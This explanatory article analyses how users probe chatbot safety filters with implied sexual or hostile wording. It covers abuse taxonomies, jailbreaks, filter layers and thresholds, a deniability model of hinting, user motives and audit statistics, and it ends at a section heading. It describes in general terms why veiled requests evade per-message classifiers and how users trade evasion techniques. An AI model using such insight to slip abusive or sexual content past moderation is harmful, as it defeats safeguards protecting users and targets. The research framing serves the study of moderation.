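# Probing chatbot safety filters with indirect wording: how implied sexual or hostile meaning gets past, and what the studies show

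## What does it mean to probe a chatbot's filter by implication?

A dinner guest who sits beside an open window and says "It's cold in here" is usually asking the host to shut it, though the sentence contains no request and doesn't mention the window. The host infers the request from the draught and from the assumption that people bring things up for a reason. Philosophers of language call this kind of meaning an implicature, a term H. P. Grice coined in 1975. To implicate something is, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words, "to mean it by saying something else". Listeners mostly infer the implied meaning without noticing. The guest can also withdraw the hint without contradiction ("but leave the window, I like the air"), whereas "please shut the window, but leave it open" contradicts itself.

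People use the same mechanism on chatbots. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini restrict sexual and abusive text, partly with filters, which are automatic checks that block or flag a message before or after the chatbot answers. Indirect probing means testing what a chatbot will say or let through by using messages whose sexual or hostile meaning a reader infers from context, though no single word states it. The person doing it may be a bored user, someone who wants the forbidden text, or a researcher engaged in red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before others do.

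OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines sexual content as content meant to arouse, and harassment as content that expresses, incites or promotes harassing language. Neither definition lists specific words, so a message that only hints at a sexual meaning breaks the policy as much as a crude one does, though it is difficult to detect.

### Explicit and implied abuse

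The standard vocabulary for this comes from research on social media. By 2017, separate groups were studying hate speech, cyberbullying and trolling with conflicting labels, and some teams classed as hate speech what others considered merely offensive. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, argued that two questions capture most of the differences: whether the language targets a specific person or entity or a generalized group, and whether the abuse is explicit or implicit. Explicit abuse uses language with a clear potential to be abusive, such as a slur. In implicit abuse, ambiguous terms, sarcasm or a lack of profanity obscure the abusive meaning. They compare this distinction to that between denotation, a word's literal meaning, and connotation, its social associations.

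The two questions give four classes. A slur aimed at a named user is explicit and directed, and a slur about an ethnic group is explicit and generalized. Waseem and colleagues illustrate the implicit and directed class with a gushing compliment on someone's intelligence, which becomes an insult once the reader learns that it was a response to a beauty-pageant contestant's poor answer. Their implicit and generalized examples include a complaint that uses the ordinary word "them" for an ethnic group.

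*Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) builds its taxonomy from the labels of 18 existing datasets. It classifies abuse by target, intensity, directness and theme. Implicit abuse relies on context, insinuation or undertone, and includes innuendo, coded language and passive-aggressive remarks. The paper's example is "Someone of your background must find this task challenging", which implies inferiority without asserting it. An earlier taxonomy tied directness to severity by treating animosity as implicit and harsher classes, such as threats, as explicit. Separating the two allows a remark to be classified as both implicit and severe.

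Both schemes describe people abusing other people rather than sexual content, and the 2025 taxonomy leaves out datasets that involve bots. They are easy enough to extend to sexual content, as the annotation scheme in *EMBRACE* (2025) does. Its annotators choose between explicit toxicity, implicit toxicity and neutral, and sexual content appears under both toxic options.

Many studies, however, use "implicit" in a narrower, mechanical sense. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, count abuse as implicit when it contains no word from a list of slurs and profanities, and they acknowledge that this differs from the linguistic notion. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues class a flat statement that someone is worthless as explicit, but a keyword rule would class it as implicit because it contains no slur or swear word. The keyword rule also makes the amount of implicit abuse depend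 heavily on how the data was collected. In the three datasets that Yin and Zubiaga examined, 74%, 46% and 1.5% of abusive posts contained no listed word. In what follows, explicit wording means language in which the words themselves carry the sexual or abusive meaning, whether or not they appear on a list.

The same sentence can fall into different classes depending on its context. If a teacher writes "You must have worked so hard on this" under a good essay, it is praise. If a manager writes it under a report full of blanks, it is mild implicit abuse directed at one person. If someone posts it below a news story about a strike, with "you" meaning everybody in the profession, the target is a group.

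### Neighbouring cases

Obfuscation changes the spelling or characters of a word but leaves the word recognisable. A swear word with an asterisk for a vowel is still explicit, because anyone who restores the spelling recovers the meaning. A hint has no altered spelling to restore. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (2026), a study of new Chinese slang, separates hints from obfuscation in its instructions for finding suspect terms, listing euphemisms as one type and homophones, abbreviations and coded language used to evade moderation as another. The distinction is not always clear. Waseem and colleagues collected examples in which the names of well-known internet companies stand in for slurs. These are common words with normal spelling, so the second meaning is nearly explicit to people who know the code and at most implied to everyone else.

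A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a chatbot give an answer its rules forbid. In the persona or role-play variety, the user assigns the chatbot a character to whom the rules supposedly do not apply. This attack aims to change which instructions the chatbot follows, so the request itself can still be crude. Users often copy the wording from one another, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) found heavy reuse of such templates in chat logs from 2023. Google's *Safety settings*, its documentation for Gemini developers, lists "jailbreak" as a separate filter category from harassment and sexually explicit content. Indirect probing instead changes how the user describes what they want. The two methods are easy to combine, as when a user sets up a fictional scene and then hints within it, and a hint that gets a forbidden answer is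 also a jailbreak by the definition above.

Innocent ambiguity, such as a clumsy question about anatomy, is harder to distinguish from probing because the text may be identical. The difference is the writer's intention, which a filter cannot observe directly. *ToxiFrench* (2025), on detecting toxic French, has one category for messages too vague to reveal their target or intent without more context, and another for hateful propositions in a polite or benevolent form.

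### Where a safeguard can stop the exchange

A chatbot may first run the user's message through a filter, usually a moderation classifier, which is a model that scores or labels text for harm. If the filter blocks the message, the chatbot generates nothing, as Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* explains. The filter may receive only one message at a time; the moderation labels in the logs that Zeng and colleagues studied apply to single messages. In that case, the filter lacks the context needed to interpret a hint that depends on something the user said two turns earlier.

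The next protection is refusal training, which makes the chatbot itself decline certain requests. The chatbot has far more context to judge by, since it normally receives the conversation so far and the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt). Refusal training may also be the only adjustable protection in use. Google leaves the configurable filters for its recent Gemini models off by default because it considers the model's own behaviour sufficient for most uses. Built-in protections against core harms, including those to child safety, always stay on.

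Developers report progress at this layer on implied harm. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in high-severity scenarios where the risk comes from the broader context and not from an explicit request. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent predecessors, although safety instructions in the system prompt helped.

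The last filter checks the chatbot's reply. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested one that received only the reply, without the question. Such a filter can detect a crude answer to a veiled question, but it is weaker when the reply makes sense only alongside the question. In the test it stopped 13 replies, and a co-author who reread them judged six to be safe. OpenAI warns developers that a refusal can also be flagged if it discusses the harmful content the chatbot declines to provide. When an application shows the reply as the chatbot writes it, OpenAI's scores arrive only after the reply is complete, so the user may already have read most of it.

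Companies also review past use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection alongside trained refusals and classifiers, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions retroactive analysis of misuse patterns. Both documents are about cyberattacks, so they are evidence of how the layers fit together, but not of how well those layers handle innuendo.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

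A moderation classifier typically gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, which OpenAI describes as the model's confidence that the text belongs in that category. The operator then picks a threshold and treats any higher score as a block.

Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and the filter scores four messages. In this invented example, a crude insult gets 0.95, a veiled insult 0.35, a harmless question containing a violent word 0.60, and a question about the weather 0.02. The filter blocks the crude insult and the harmless question. Blocking the harmless question is a wrongful block, and passing the veiled insult is a miss, which means that harmful text gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 catches the veiled insult but still blocks the harmless question, and raising it to 0.70 lets both through. No threshold gets all four right, because the harmless question scores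 higher than the veiled insult, so fixing both errors requires better scores.

Real classifiers can score a harmless question higher than a harmful one. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test, a harmless question about a judo choke scored 0.88, while a question about shooting a politician scored 0.47. The threshold was 0.50, so the filter blocked the judo question and let the shooting question through.

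In one study, raising an input filter's threshold let through more harmless prompts but also more harmful ones. The study tested a small open model on 720 prompts labelled harmful and 250 labelled harmless. Without the filter, the model answered 73% of the harmful prompts and left 1.2% of the harmless ones unanswered. With the threshold at 0.50, it answered only 2.4% of the harmful prompts but left 10.8% of the harmless ones unanswered. At 0.765, those figures were 4.6% and 4.0%. "Answered" here means only that the model replied. A co-author read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that 34 were harmful. The harmful prompts were not built out of hints, so these percentages don't measure how often hints get through.

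Google notes that its Gemini filters act on the probability that content is unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. A veiled threat may well get a lower probability score than a friendly insult, even though the threat could do more harm.

When a company sets a filter's threshold, it chooses between blocking more harmless requests and letting more harmful ones through. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A similar margin for sexual hints would presumably also block a good deal of ordinary romance fiction.

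### Three aims

People who type hostile or sexual hints at a chatbot have different aims. Some are insulting the chatbot, so the hostility is in the user's message and the reply may be mild. Others want forbidden text, such as an erotic scene or a racist joke. These users may be polite throughout, and the harm is in the reply, which targets nobody in the conversation. Still others want the chatbot to turn hostile or sexual toward them, so the harm is in the reply and directed at the user. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues have a class for abuse aimed at the author of the post being answered. It describes this last situation fairly well, although they devised it for exchanges between people.

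The sentence about hard work can serve any of these purposes. A user who types it after a wrong answer is being sarcastic to the chatbot. One who asks for a dozen similar lines to send to a colleague wants the chatbot to write the sarcasm. One who submits a poem and coaxes the chatbot into sneering at it wants the sarcasm directed at themselves.

Zeng and colleagues use three slightly different categories: hostility toward the assistant, coercion such as jailbreaks, and requests for harmful content. Coercion seems better understood as a means, since someone might use a jailbreak to get forbidden text or to be insulted. The paper's main warning is that a content classifier can detect toxic content but cannot tell whether the user aimed it at the assistant or requested it, and this holds however coercion is classified. Of 223 user messages that the moderation labels marked as harassment or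 hate but a list of hostile phrases did not, only about 8% were aimed at the assistant.

The user's aim also affects which filter can catch the exchange. The input filter can catch an insult to the chatbot if the wording gives it away. When a veiled request gets a crude reply, the reply filter can catch the reply. The exchange is hardest to catch when both sides stay veiled. If the user hints and the chatbot answers with a warm "yes, of course", neither message contains anything to block when scored by itself.

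## Why do users hint instead of asking outright?

Hinting usually takes longer than asking, and the listener may miss the point. Earlier theories, including Grice's, treated conversation as cooperative, and the best-known theory of politeness explained indirect requests as a way to protect the listener's dignity. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) argued that cooperation alone cannot explain sexual come-ons, veiled threats and bribes, because the speaker often doesn't know whether the listener is an ally or an opponent. Hinting gives the speaker plausible deniability in these cases. Because a hint also has an innocent reading, a willing listener can act on it, but an unwilling one can't easily punish the speaker.

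### The bribe in numbers

Their central example is a driver stopped for running a red light. The police officer may be corrupt and take a bribe, or honest and arrest anyone who offers one, and the driver can't tell which. He can say nothing and accept the ticket, offer money openly, or remark that perhaps they could settle the matter on the spot. A corrupt officer understands the remark, takes the bribe and lets him go. An honest officer understands it too but couldn't prove bribery in court, so the driver only gets the ticket.

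Suppose the bribe costs $50, the ticket $100 and an arrest $500. These amounts follow one of the ratios that Lee and Pinker (2010), in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, used when they tested the theory. The driver's average cost is then:

| Share of honest officers | Say nothing | Ask openly | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| 10% | $100 | $95 | $55 |
| 50% | $100 | $275 | $75 |
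| 90% | $100 | $455 | $95 |
| 100% | $100 | $500 | $100 |

In the 10% row, an open offer costs $50 nine times out of ten and $500 the tenth time, which averages $95. An open offer costs less on average than silence only if fewer than one in nine officers is honest. That cut-off is (ticket − bribe) ÷ (arrest − bribe), here 50 ÷ 450. If the ticket cost $450, the cut-off would rise to eight in nine, because a successful bribe would save the driver $400 instead of $50.

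The hint never does worse than the alternatives in this table, but only because the example assumes that every corrupt officer acts on it and no honest officer does. If both kinds acted on it half the time, a hint would cost halfway between silence and an open offer ($97.50 in the 10% row), and the driver would do better with the cheaper of those two. So hinting helps the driver only if honest officers need more certainty to act than corrupt ones. Lee and Pinker imagine a corrupt officer who acts when he is 80% certain the remark is a bribe and an honest one who waits for 99%, so the driver should pick a remark that leaves the officer's certainty between those levels. It is plausible that honest officers need more certainty, because innocent drivers make the same remarks and a failed arrest can bring a lawsuit.

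A hint can also be too vague. If only half the corrupt officers understand it, and 5% of all officers are honest, hinting costs about $76 on average, compared with about $73 for openly offering a bribe.

To test the model, Lee and Pinker asked Harvard students to imagine being stopped by police in a country where police corruption is widespread, and to divide 100 points among four ways of wording a bribe, from very vague to overt. The 23 students whose answers they analysed preferred vaguer wordings when more officers were honest, and more direct ones when the ticket was expensive. As the model requires, they also thought an honest officer was less likely to arrest them for a hint than a corrupt officer was to accept it. Because the study asked a small group to imagine a crime, it is better evidence that people understand the strategy than that they use it. Contrary to the model, many students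 stayed fairly vague even when every officer was corrupt, although they had no financial reason to.

### Hints that fool nobody

According to the theory, open requests also carry social risks. A diner who tries to bribe a head waiter is unlikely to be arrested, but an open offer treats the waiter as someone who sells tables rather than someone who assigns them as he pleases, and a refusal is awkward for both. A sexual proposition to a friend carries the same kind of risk. Lee and Pinker gave 114 people several short scenarios and asked what the speaker would probably say. For a man propositioning a woman after a date, 91% chose a hint, compared with 86% for a professor threatening a student and 58% for a bribe. When a new employee needed a colleague's help, however, no more than 34% chose a hint, even if the favour was large and the colleague senior. Participants preferred an apologetic but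 plain request in that case, so hinting seems to be more than extra politeness.

People also hint when the meaning is obvious. In another experiment, with 31 students, most said the officer would be 99% certain of a thinly veiled bribe and 100% certain of an open one. According to Lee and Pinker, that last percentage point matters because an open request becomes common knowledge, meaning each person knows that the other knows, and so on. After a hint, a friend who declines can pretend not to have noticed, and the friendship can go on as before.

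### From the police officer to the filter

Much of this reasoning doesn't apply to a filter, which can't be offended and may delay the user by only a few seconds when it blocks a request. In the bribe example, this is like cutting the cost of an arrest from $500 to $100, the same as the ticket. An open offer then costs the same as a hint in every row of the table. If failure carries no extra penalty, deniability gives the user no reason to hint.

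The user may still hint because a hint is more likely to get through, but this advantage is different from deniability. The honest officer understands the hint but lacks proof, whereas a filter may score the hint below its threshold, leaving the user with nothing to deny.

Bans give users some of the driver's reason to hint. Suppose one blocked message in fifty leads to a ban, and the user minds losing the account as much as the driver minds an arrest. The average cost of a block is then $108, and asking openly is still better than giving up unless the chance of a block exceeds 86%. But the risk of a ban grows with retries, reaching about 18% after ten blocked messages.

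A person who reviews the logs also resembles the honest officer. The reviewer may understand a hint and still hesitate to ban the account, because innocent users write similar sentences and a wrongful ban loses a customer. But the reviewer may have the entire conversation, not just one remark as the officer does, and thirty hints in a row are hard to explain as innocent. Lee and Pinker's data also suggest that distance doesn't always help the speaker. In the dating scenario, participants expected a friend who heard about the remark second-hand to be more certain of its meaning than the woman herself.

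The social risks of asking outright apply to chatbots only when users have other people in mind. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the role-play service Character.AI, includes people who would be embarrassed if others knew about their chats. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes users who explore sexual material with chatbots because they fear that people offline would find it unacceptable. It is hard to say how this affects their wording. They may be more guarded if they worry about the logs, or blunter than with any human if they consider the chat private.

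The original theory applies almost unchanged in one case, when a user wants a veiled insult or threat to send to someone else. The user needs deniability toward the recipient, and so wants implied wording from the chatbot whether or not a filter is in the way.

### Trial and error as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation is that users reword blocked messages until one passes, without necessarily thinking about deniability. If filters catch hints less often than outright requests, this trial and error leads users to hints, and they then share the wordings that worked.

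Several findings fit this account. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) found that users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, treat its restrictions as puzzles and share what they learn. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) found that players on the online game platform reworded messages after its filter masked them, though they were writing to other people rather than to a chatbot. Chatbot users also commonly retry requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that about 31% of user messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations, are further attempts at an earlier request, though most of those presumably have nothing to do with filters.

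The order of a user's messages would help separate the two explanations. Pinker and colleagues describe a cautious driver who starts with small talk and becomes more direct as the officer responds. A user testing a filter should tend to do the opposite, starting with a plain request and then hinting after the filter blocks it. But someone who already knows that plain requests fail may begin with a hint, so new users would be the best group to study.

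Comparing hints with altered spellings is another way to test whether users hint to get past filters or to keep deniability. A swear word with an asterisk in it may pass a crude filter, but the writer can't plausibly claim an innocent meaning. If both methods work equally well, users who care only about getting through should switch to altered spellings as readily as to hints, while those who want deniability should prefer hints. A platform could also announce stricter bans for explicit requests and check whether more users hint in their first message. An increase would suggest that users are protecting themselves, because those who only adapt to blocks would have little reason to change their first attempt.

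All of this requires complete logs, including blocked messages. Most of the evidence on motives comes from interviews, surveys and forum posts, which can't provide such logs. For users who face only a filter, trial and error seems the better explanation, because a blocked message has few consequences and they have little need to deny what they meant. Deniability is a more plausible motive when users expect a person to read their messages.

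### What users say about their motives

The most detailed account of sexual role-play comes from research on Character.AI, where users write descriptions of characters and share the resulting chatbots. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,468 of these descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts by users. Of the most popular characters, 63% had descriptions that set up an intimate relationship with the user, from an established marriage to a secret crush.

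Some posters complained that characters turned romantic or sexual without invitation, even in stories about family life, and one warned other readers that a scene of coercion might distress them. Complaints that the chatbot held back were far more common. Character.AI had tightened its restrictions, presumably because many of its users were minors, and posters reported that filters now stopped mild affection such as cuddling and could cut off a reply halfway through. Some asked one another how to get around the filters, compared techniques and congratulated those who succeeded. Kieserman and colleagues reworded all the posts they quote to protect the writers, so readers can't tell from the study how much of the advice involved hints.

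Hinting is only one response to a stricter filter. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that users frustrated by new limits often recommended platforms with looser ones. These complaints should not be taken as typical of companion users in general. Sexual role-play was the main subject of under 8% of the relationship posts in *Me and My Bot* (2026), although people may censor themselves on public forums.

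Writing fiction may be a third reason to hint. Some of the Character.AI posters used the chatbots to overcome writer's block or continue fan fiction, and liked that they couldn't predict the chatbots' ideas. One complained that a character had proposed marriage after a single compliment, when the poster wanted the romance to develop slowly. For such a user, implied wording may be part of a good love story, so they would probably keep hinting even on a platform with no filter.

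People who attack chatbots as a hobby or a job describe other motives. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They recruited the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaks, including penetration testers, researchers, an artist and an inventory manager at a cannabis farm. Most did it for fun. One wanted a fight scene between two fictional characters, settled for a story in which they discussed their feelings, and found it more entertaining than a fight. Another described curiosity turning into "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" that could last an hour or two.

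Security was a motive too. Many interviewees worried about what might happen if nobody tested these systems in public, and one wanted to show that the safeguards would fail against a clever opponent. Some tested models for a living, while others hoped the work would get them hired or enjoyed the attention a successful post could bring.

Ordinary users give similar reasons. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had at first refused, which Grosse and Ebert counted as jailbreaking. They often did so out of curiosity, for fun or to find information. This definition would include someone who politely rephrased a medical question after a mistaken refusal.

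These methods are worst at finding malicious motives. All of Inie and colleagues' interviewees said they meant no harm, but the researchers had recruited people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime. One interviewee did say that other people might use chatbots for bullying on social media. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* has the closest thing to an admission, since it lists dominating a chatbot for a feeling of power and control among the motives it records. But that hostility is directed at a machine, so it is little evidence of how many users want abusive text to send to a person.

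## How often do users do this, and why is it hard to count?

Researchers were counting abuse aimed at conversational systems years before ChatGPT, often by keyword search. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) searched 600,000 conversations between US customers and a voice assistant for keywords and found abuse in about 5%, most of it sexually explicit. Earlier studies of other systems had reported 11% and 30%.

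Because the researchers couldn't quote customers, they condensed what they found into 109 typical utterances in four classes of sexual harassment: questions about the assistant's gender or sexuality, sexualised comments, sexualised insults, and sexual requests or demands. They then tried these on systems such as Alexa and Siri and asked crowd workers to rate the replies. Polite refusals scored best overall, though ratings varied by class. The search found only conversations that contained a listed word, so the 5% figure leaves out users who implied any of the four kinds of harassment in innocent language.

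*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) came closer to counting implicit abuse. Eight gender-studies students read 6,837 messages sent to three chatbots, along with the preceding exchange, and labelled any abuse as explicit or implicit. About 16% of the abuse was implicit, such as a remark that the chatbot should quit its job.

That figure is unreliable because the students barely agreed on which abuse was implicit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.26, compared with 0.69 for whether a message was abusive at all. Individual students were fairly consistent when they relabelled the same messages, so they seem to have had different ideas of what "implicit" means. The researchers also used keywords to choose most of the messages, which may have favoured explicit wording, although they took steps to limit this.

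The researchers labelled every message for only one of the three chatbots, which sold carbon offsets and attracted people who wanted to argue about climate change. About 6.7% of those labels marked abuse. If 16% of that abuse was implicit, implied abuse would make up around 1% of messages. This is a very rough guess, and it mostly covers insults to the chatbot rather than requests for forbidden text.

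### The 2026 audit

The most detailed count is the September 2026 audit by Zeng and colleagues. It covers 777,453 English conversations with 25 models, containing about 1.5 million user messages. Two public sites collected the conversations between April and August 2023. One was a demo of the open chatbot Vicuna, and the other was Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare different models' answers.

The audit used 92 search patterns for profanity, insults, threats, jailbreaks, sexual coercion, demanding speech, identity hate and false claims of authority. It also used the labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier that came with the data. The patterns flagged 2.12% of user messages and the classifier flagged 3.65%, mostly for sexual content. At least one of the two methods flagged 4.96% of messages and 6.82% of conversations.

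Zeng and colleagues compared the word list with the classifier's harassment and hate labels to see whether the two detectors measure the same thing. The detectors agreed on about 97.2% of messages, but each left almost everything unflagged, so two unrelated detectors with the same flag rates would have agreed on about 96.8%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.12. Just a tenth of the messages that the word list flagged also had a harassment or hate label.

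Many flags were wrong. An AI judge reread samples of the flagged messages to estimate precision, the share of flags that are correct. Profanity flags were correct only 11.5% of the time, usually because the swearing was in fiction or pasted text or wasn't aimed at the assistant, while jailbreak flags were correct 82.4% of the time. The audit's corrected rate can be reconstructed from its counts:

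| Flagged by | Messages | Estimated precision | Genuine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | about 11,300 |
| Harassment or hate label only | 13,244 | 8.1% | about 1,100 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | about 1,100 |

The corrected total is about 13,500 messages, or 0.90% of everything users sent. Only part of the drop from 4.96% comes from error correction, because the correction started from a narrower 3.00% that excludes messages the classifier flagged only for sexual content, violence or self-harm. A request for an erotic story that didn't match the word list would count toward the 4.96% but not the 0.90%. The lower figure therefore estimates how often users mistreated the assistant, and is a poor measure of how many users wanted forbidden text.

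Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for chatbots in general. People visit a comparison site partly to test models. *Sexual queries on AI chatbots make up 10% of total questions* (Sharma, 2023) reports that the dataset's creators acknowledged that most of its users were enthusiasts and researchers. The models are also all more than three years old. Most importantly, the audit has no category for indirect probing, and no other published figure isolates it.

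### Why hints escape both detectors

The word list flags only messages that contain a listed phrase. Zeng and colleagues tightened the patterns to reduce false alarms, accepting that the list would miss more cases. The classifier doesn't need a particular phrase, but it scored each message in isolation and can't tell whom the content is aimed at, so it would probably miss sarcastic praise for the assistant's hard work.

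The precision check couldn't recover these cases because the judge reread only flagged messages, without the surrounding conversation. Correcting for precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the cases the detectors missed.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the classifier used in the audit, OpenAI's moderation tool, missed most toxic prompts in 2023. Four researchers labelled opening prompts from the Vicuna demo, after another tool had screened out those very unlikely to be toxic, and judged 7.1% of 10,166 prompts toxic. OpenAI's tool caught only 11.7% of the toxic prompts in the test set, so it would have flagged roughly 1% of all prompts. In the audit, it flagged about 4% of first messages. The tool or the visitors may have changed between the two studies, so the 11.7% can't be used to correct the audit's figures.

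One member of Zeng's team also read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment (13.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.5% to 30.6%). If that rate held for all unflagged messages, the detectors would have missed mistreatment in about 13% of all user messages, far more than they flagged. Even at the bottom of the interval, the missed cases would roughly equal the flagged ones.

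The 29 messages came from one part of the dataset and weren't a random sample, so the true uncertainty is even wider. Three of the four missed cases were templates that requested harmful content or applied pressure through role-play, and the fourth was explicit sexual coercion in a role-play. None was described as a hint. The check shows that the detectors miss a good deal, including some explicit wording, but not how much of what they miss is implied.

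### Timing, models and apologies

The audit's patterns may be more useful than its totals. Jailbreak attempts and other coercive messages were most common at the start of a conversation. The word list flagged them in 1.14% of first messages and 0.53% of second messages, after which the rate rose partway back. Many users apparently arrived with a prepared prompt. Profanity, insults and threats rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages. The rate also rose when counting only conversations that lasted at least twelve turns, so hostile users staying longer doesn't explain the increase.

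Zeng and colleagues interpret the later rise as growing frustration. That is plausible, but the flags are uncorrected, and the profanity patterns were usually wrong. Some of the increase could come from stories that became cruder as they went on.

The measured drop in coercive language after the first message is harder to interpret. It would appear if users switched to hints after a plain request failed, as the trial-and-error explanation predicts, because neither detector can identify hints. But it would also appear if users gave up or if the first prompt worked.

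Rates of abuse also differed widely between models. Among the 24 with enough data, the share of conversations in which the classifier flagged a user for harassment or hate ranged from 0.54% for Claude 1 to 7.21% for a small open model called FastChat-T5, a thirteenfold difference. Most of this spread reflects which users each model attracted, or what those users came to do, rather than how much the model's replies annoyed them. Zeng and colleagues separated users' first messages, written before any reply, from later ones. The rate for first messages varied 36-fold between models (15-fold after removing duplicate prompts), compared with about sevenfold for later messages. Any overall rate therefore depends on which models are in the log.

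Comparing models can give a misleading picture of how apologies relate to hostility. Within conversations, users were more hostile after the assistant apologised. The word list flagged 3.16% of the messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of the others. But models that apologised more received less hostility after their replies (a correlation of −0.47 across models).

Users can be more likely to insult a model after it apologises, even if a model that apologises more often receives fewer insults overall. In an invented example, a polite model apologises in 20% of its replies, and users insult it after 1% of apologies and 0.5% of other replies. A rougher model apologises in only 5% of its replies, and users insult it after 4% of apologies and 2% of other replies. For both models, insults are twice as likely after an apology, but the polite model receives insults after 0.6% of all its replies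 and the rougher one after 2.1%. The polite model could have calmer users or make fewer mistakes.

Apologies may not be what provokes people, because assistants often apologise when they have made an error or are refusing a request, either of which could annoy the user. In a sample of genuine apologies, 57% came with a refusal or no real answer. The association remained when the researchers excluded refusals, and weakened but didn't disappear when they accounted for whether the user was already hostile. Establishing the cause would require an experiment.

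### Newer logs

More recent data covers today's commercial services better, but the detectors have the same weakness. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared through public links between April 2023 and October 2025. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9% of user messages, and another classifier, Detoxify, flagged 4.1%. With OpenAI's tool, the rate ranged from 1.3% on Perplexity, which is mainly used for search, to 4.0% on Grok. People choose which chats to publish, so they may leave out embarrassing requests or show off a successful jailbreak.

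Rates are much higher in some settings. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) reports that 26.78% of user-posted dialogues with companion chatbots contained material scoring above 0.5 for sexual content, harassment, violence or self-harm. People may well post their most striking dialogues, so this figure probably isn't typical even of companion users.

The most representative sample of messages doesn't show how often users probe safety filters with indirect wording. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. Games and role-play made up 0.4% of them, but none of the 24 topics was sexual or hostile content, so an erotic story might have been filed under fiction. The sample also leaves out deleted conversations and banned accounts, which are obvious places to look for people who test the rules.

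The latest figures are again word counts, so they miss veiled insults. The company Searchable analysed 8 million messages that people who had opted in exchanged with Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT from September 2025 to September 2026. TechRadar's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* reports that the company found 19.1 derogatory words per 10,000 and that a third of US users had sworn at or insulted their chatbot.

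### Counting what contains no keyword

Some ways of labelling data hide successful hints. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, sorted 2.2 million conversations by toxicity scores because they considered users' intent too hard to measure. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the assistant were toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user was. They labelled everything else "normal", including any conversation in which a polite hint drew a toxic reply.

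Conversations where only the chatbot's side was flagged are a better place to look for hints. Yan and colleagues don't report how common these were, but their totals allow an estimate. OpenAI's tool flagged something in 9.4% of conversations and flagged a user message in 6.8%. If the first figure counts flags on either side, the remaining 2.6% had a flagged reply and no flagged user message. With Detoxify, the same subtraction gives 0.9%.

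Some of these conversations probably contain hints that worked. Others will be innocent questions about violent events, false alarms, or plain requests that the classifier missed. The group also leaves out hints that failed and exchanges in which both the user and the chatbot used only indirect language, so the true rate of indirect probing could be higher or lower than 2.6%.

People could instead read a random sample, but it would have to be large. Suppose one unflagged message in 200 contains a hint. Someone who read 29 messages, as in the audit's check, would have an 86% chance of finding none. Finding about 50 would mean reading 10,000 messages, preferably with the conversations around them. If the readers also mistook 1% of the innocent messages for hints, they would add about 100 false cases, so two-thirds of the messages they identified would be innocent. The error rate may be higher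 than 1%, since the *ConvAbuse* students agreed so little on implicit abuse.

Even an accurate count of messages wouldn't show how many people use hints. When the 2023 dataset came out, Futurism's *One in Ten Chatbot Users Are Big Time Horndogs, Researchers Find* reported a share of conversations as a share of users. The underlying analysis grouped 100,000 conversations by topic and put 5.71% in a cluster of erotic storytelling and 3.91% in one of sexual fantasies and role-play. A few busy users could account for many of these conversations, and the public data has no user identifiers to check this.

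Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, examined more than 500,000 English ChatGPT conversations from WildChat and found that over a third involved fiction. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Study Reveals 2% of Users Drove 80% of AI Stories* reports that more than a quarter of that fiction was explicitly adult, and that 2% of the accounts that wrote fiction produced over 80% of the output. If hinting is similarly concentrated, a few persistent users could double the measured rate, or halve it by leaving the site.

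## Why do filters miss harm that is only implied?

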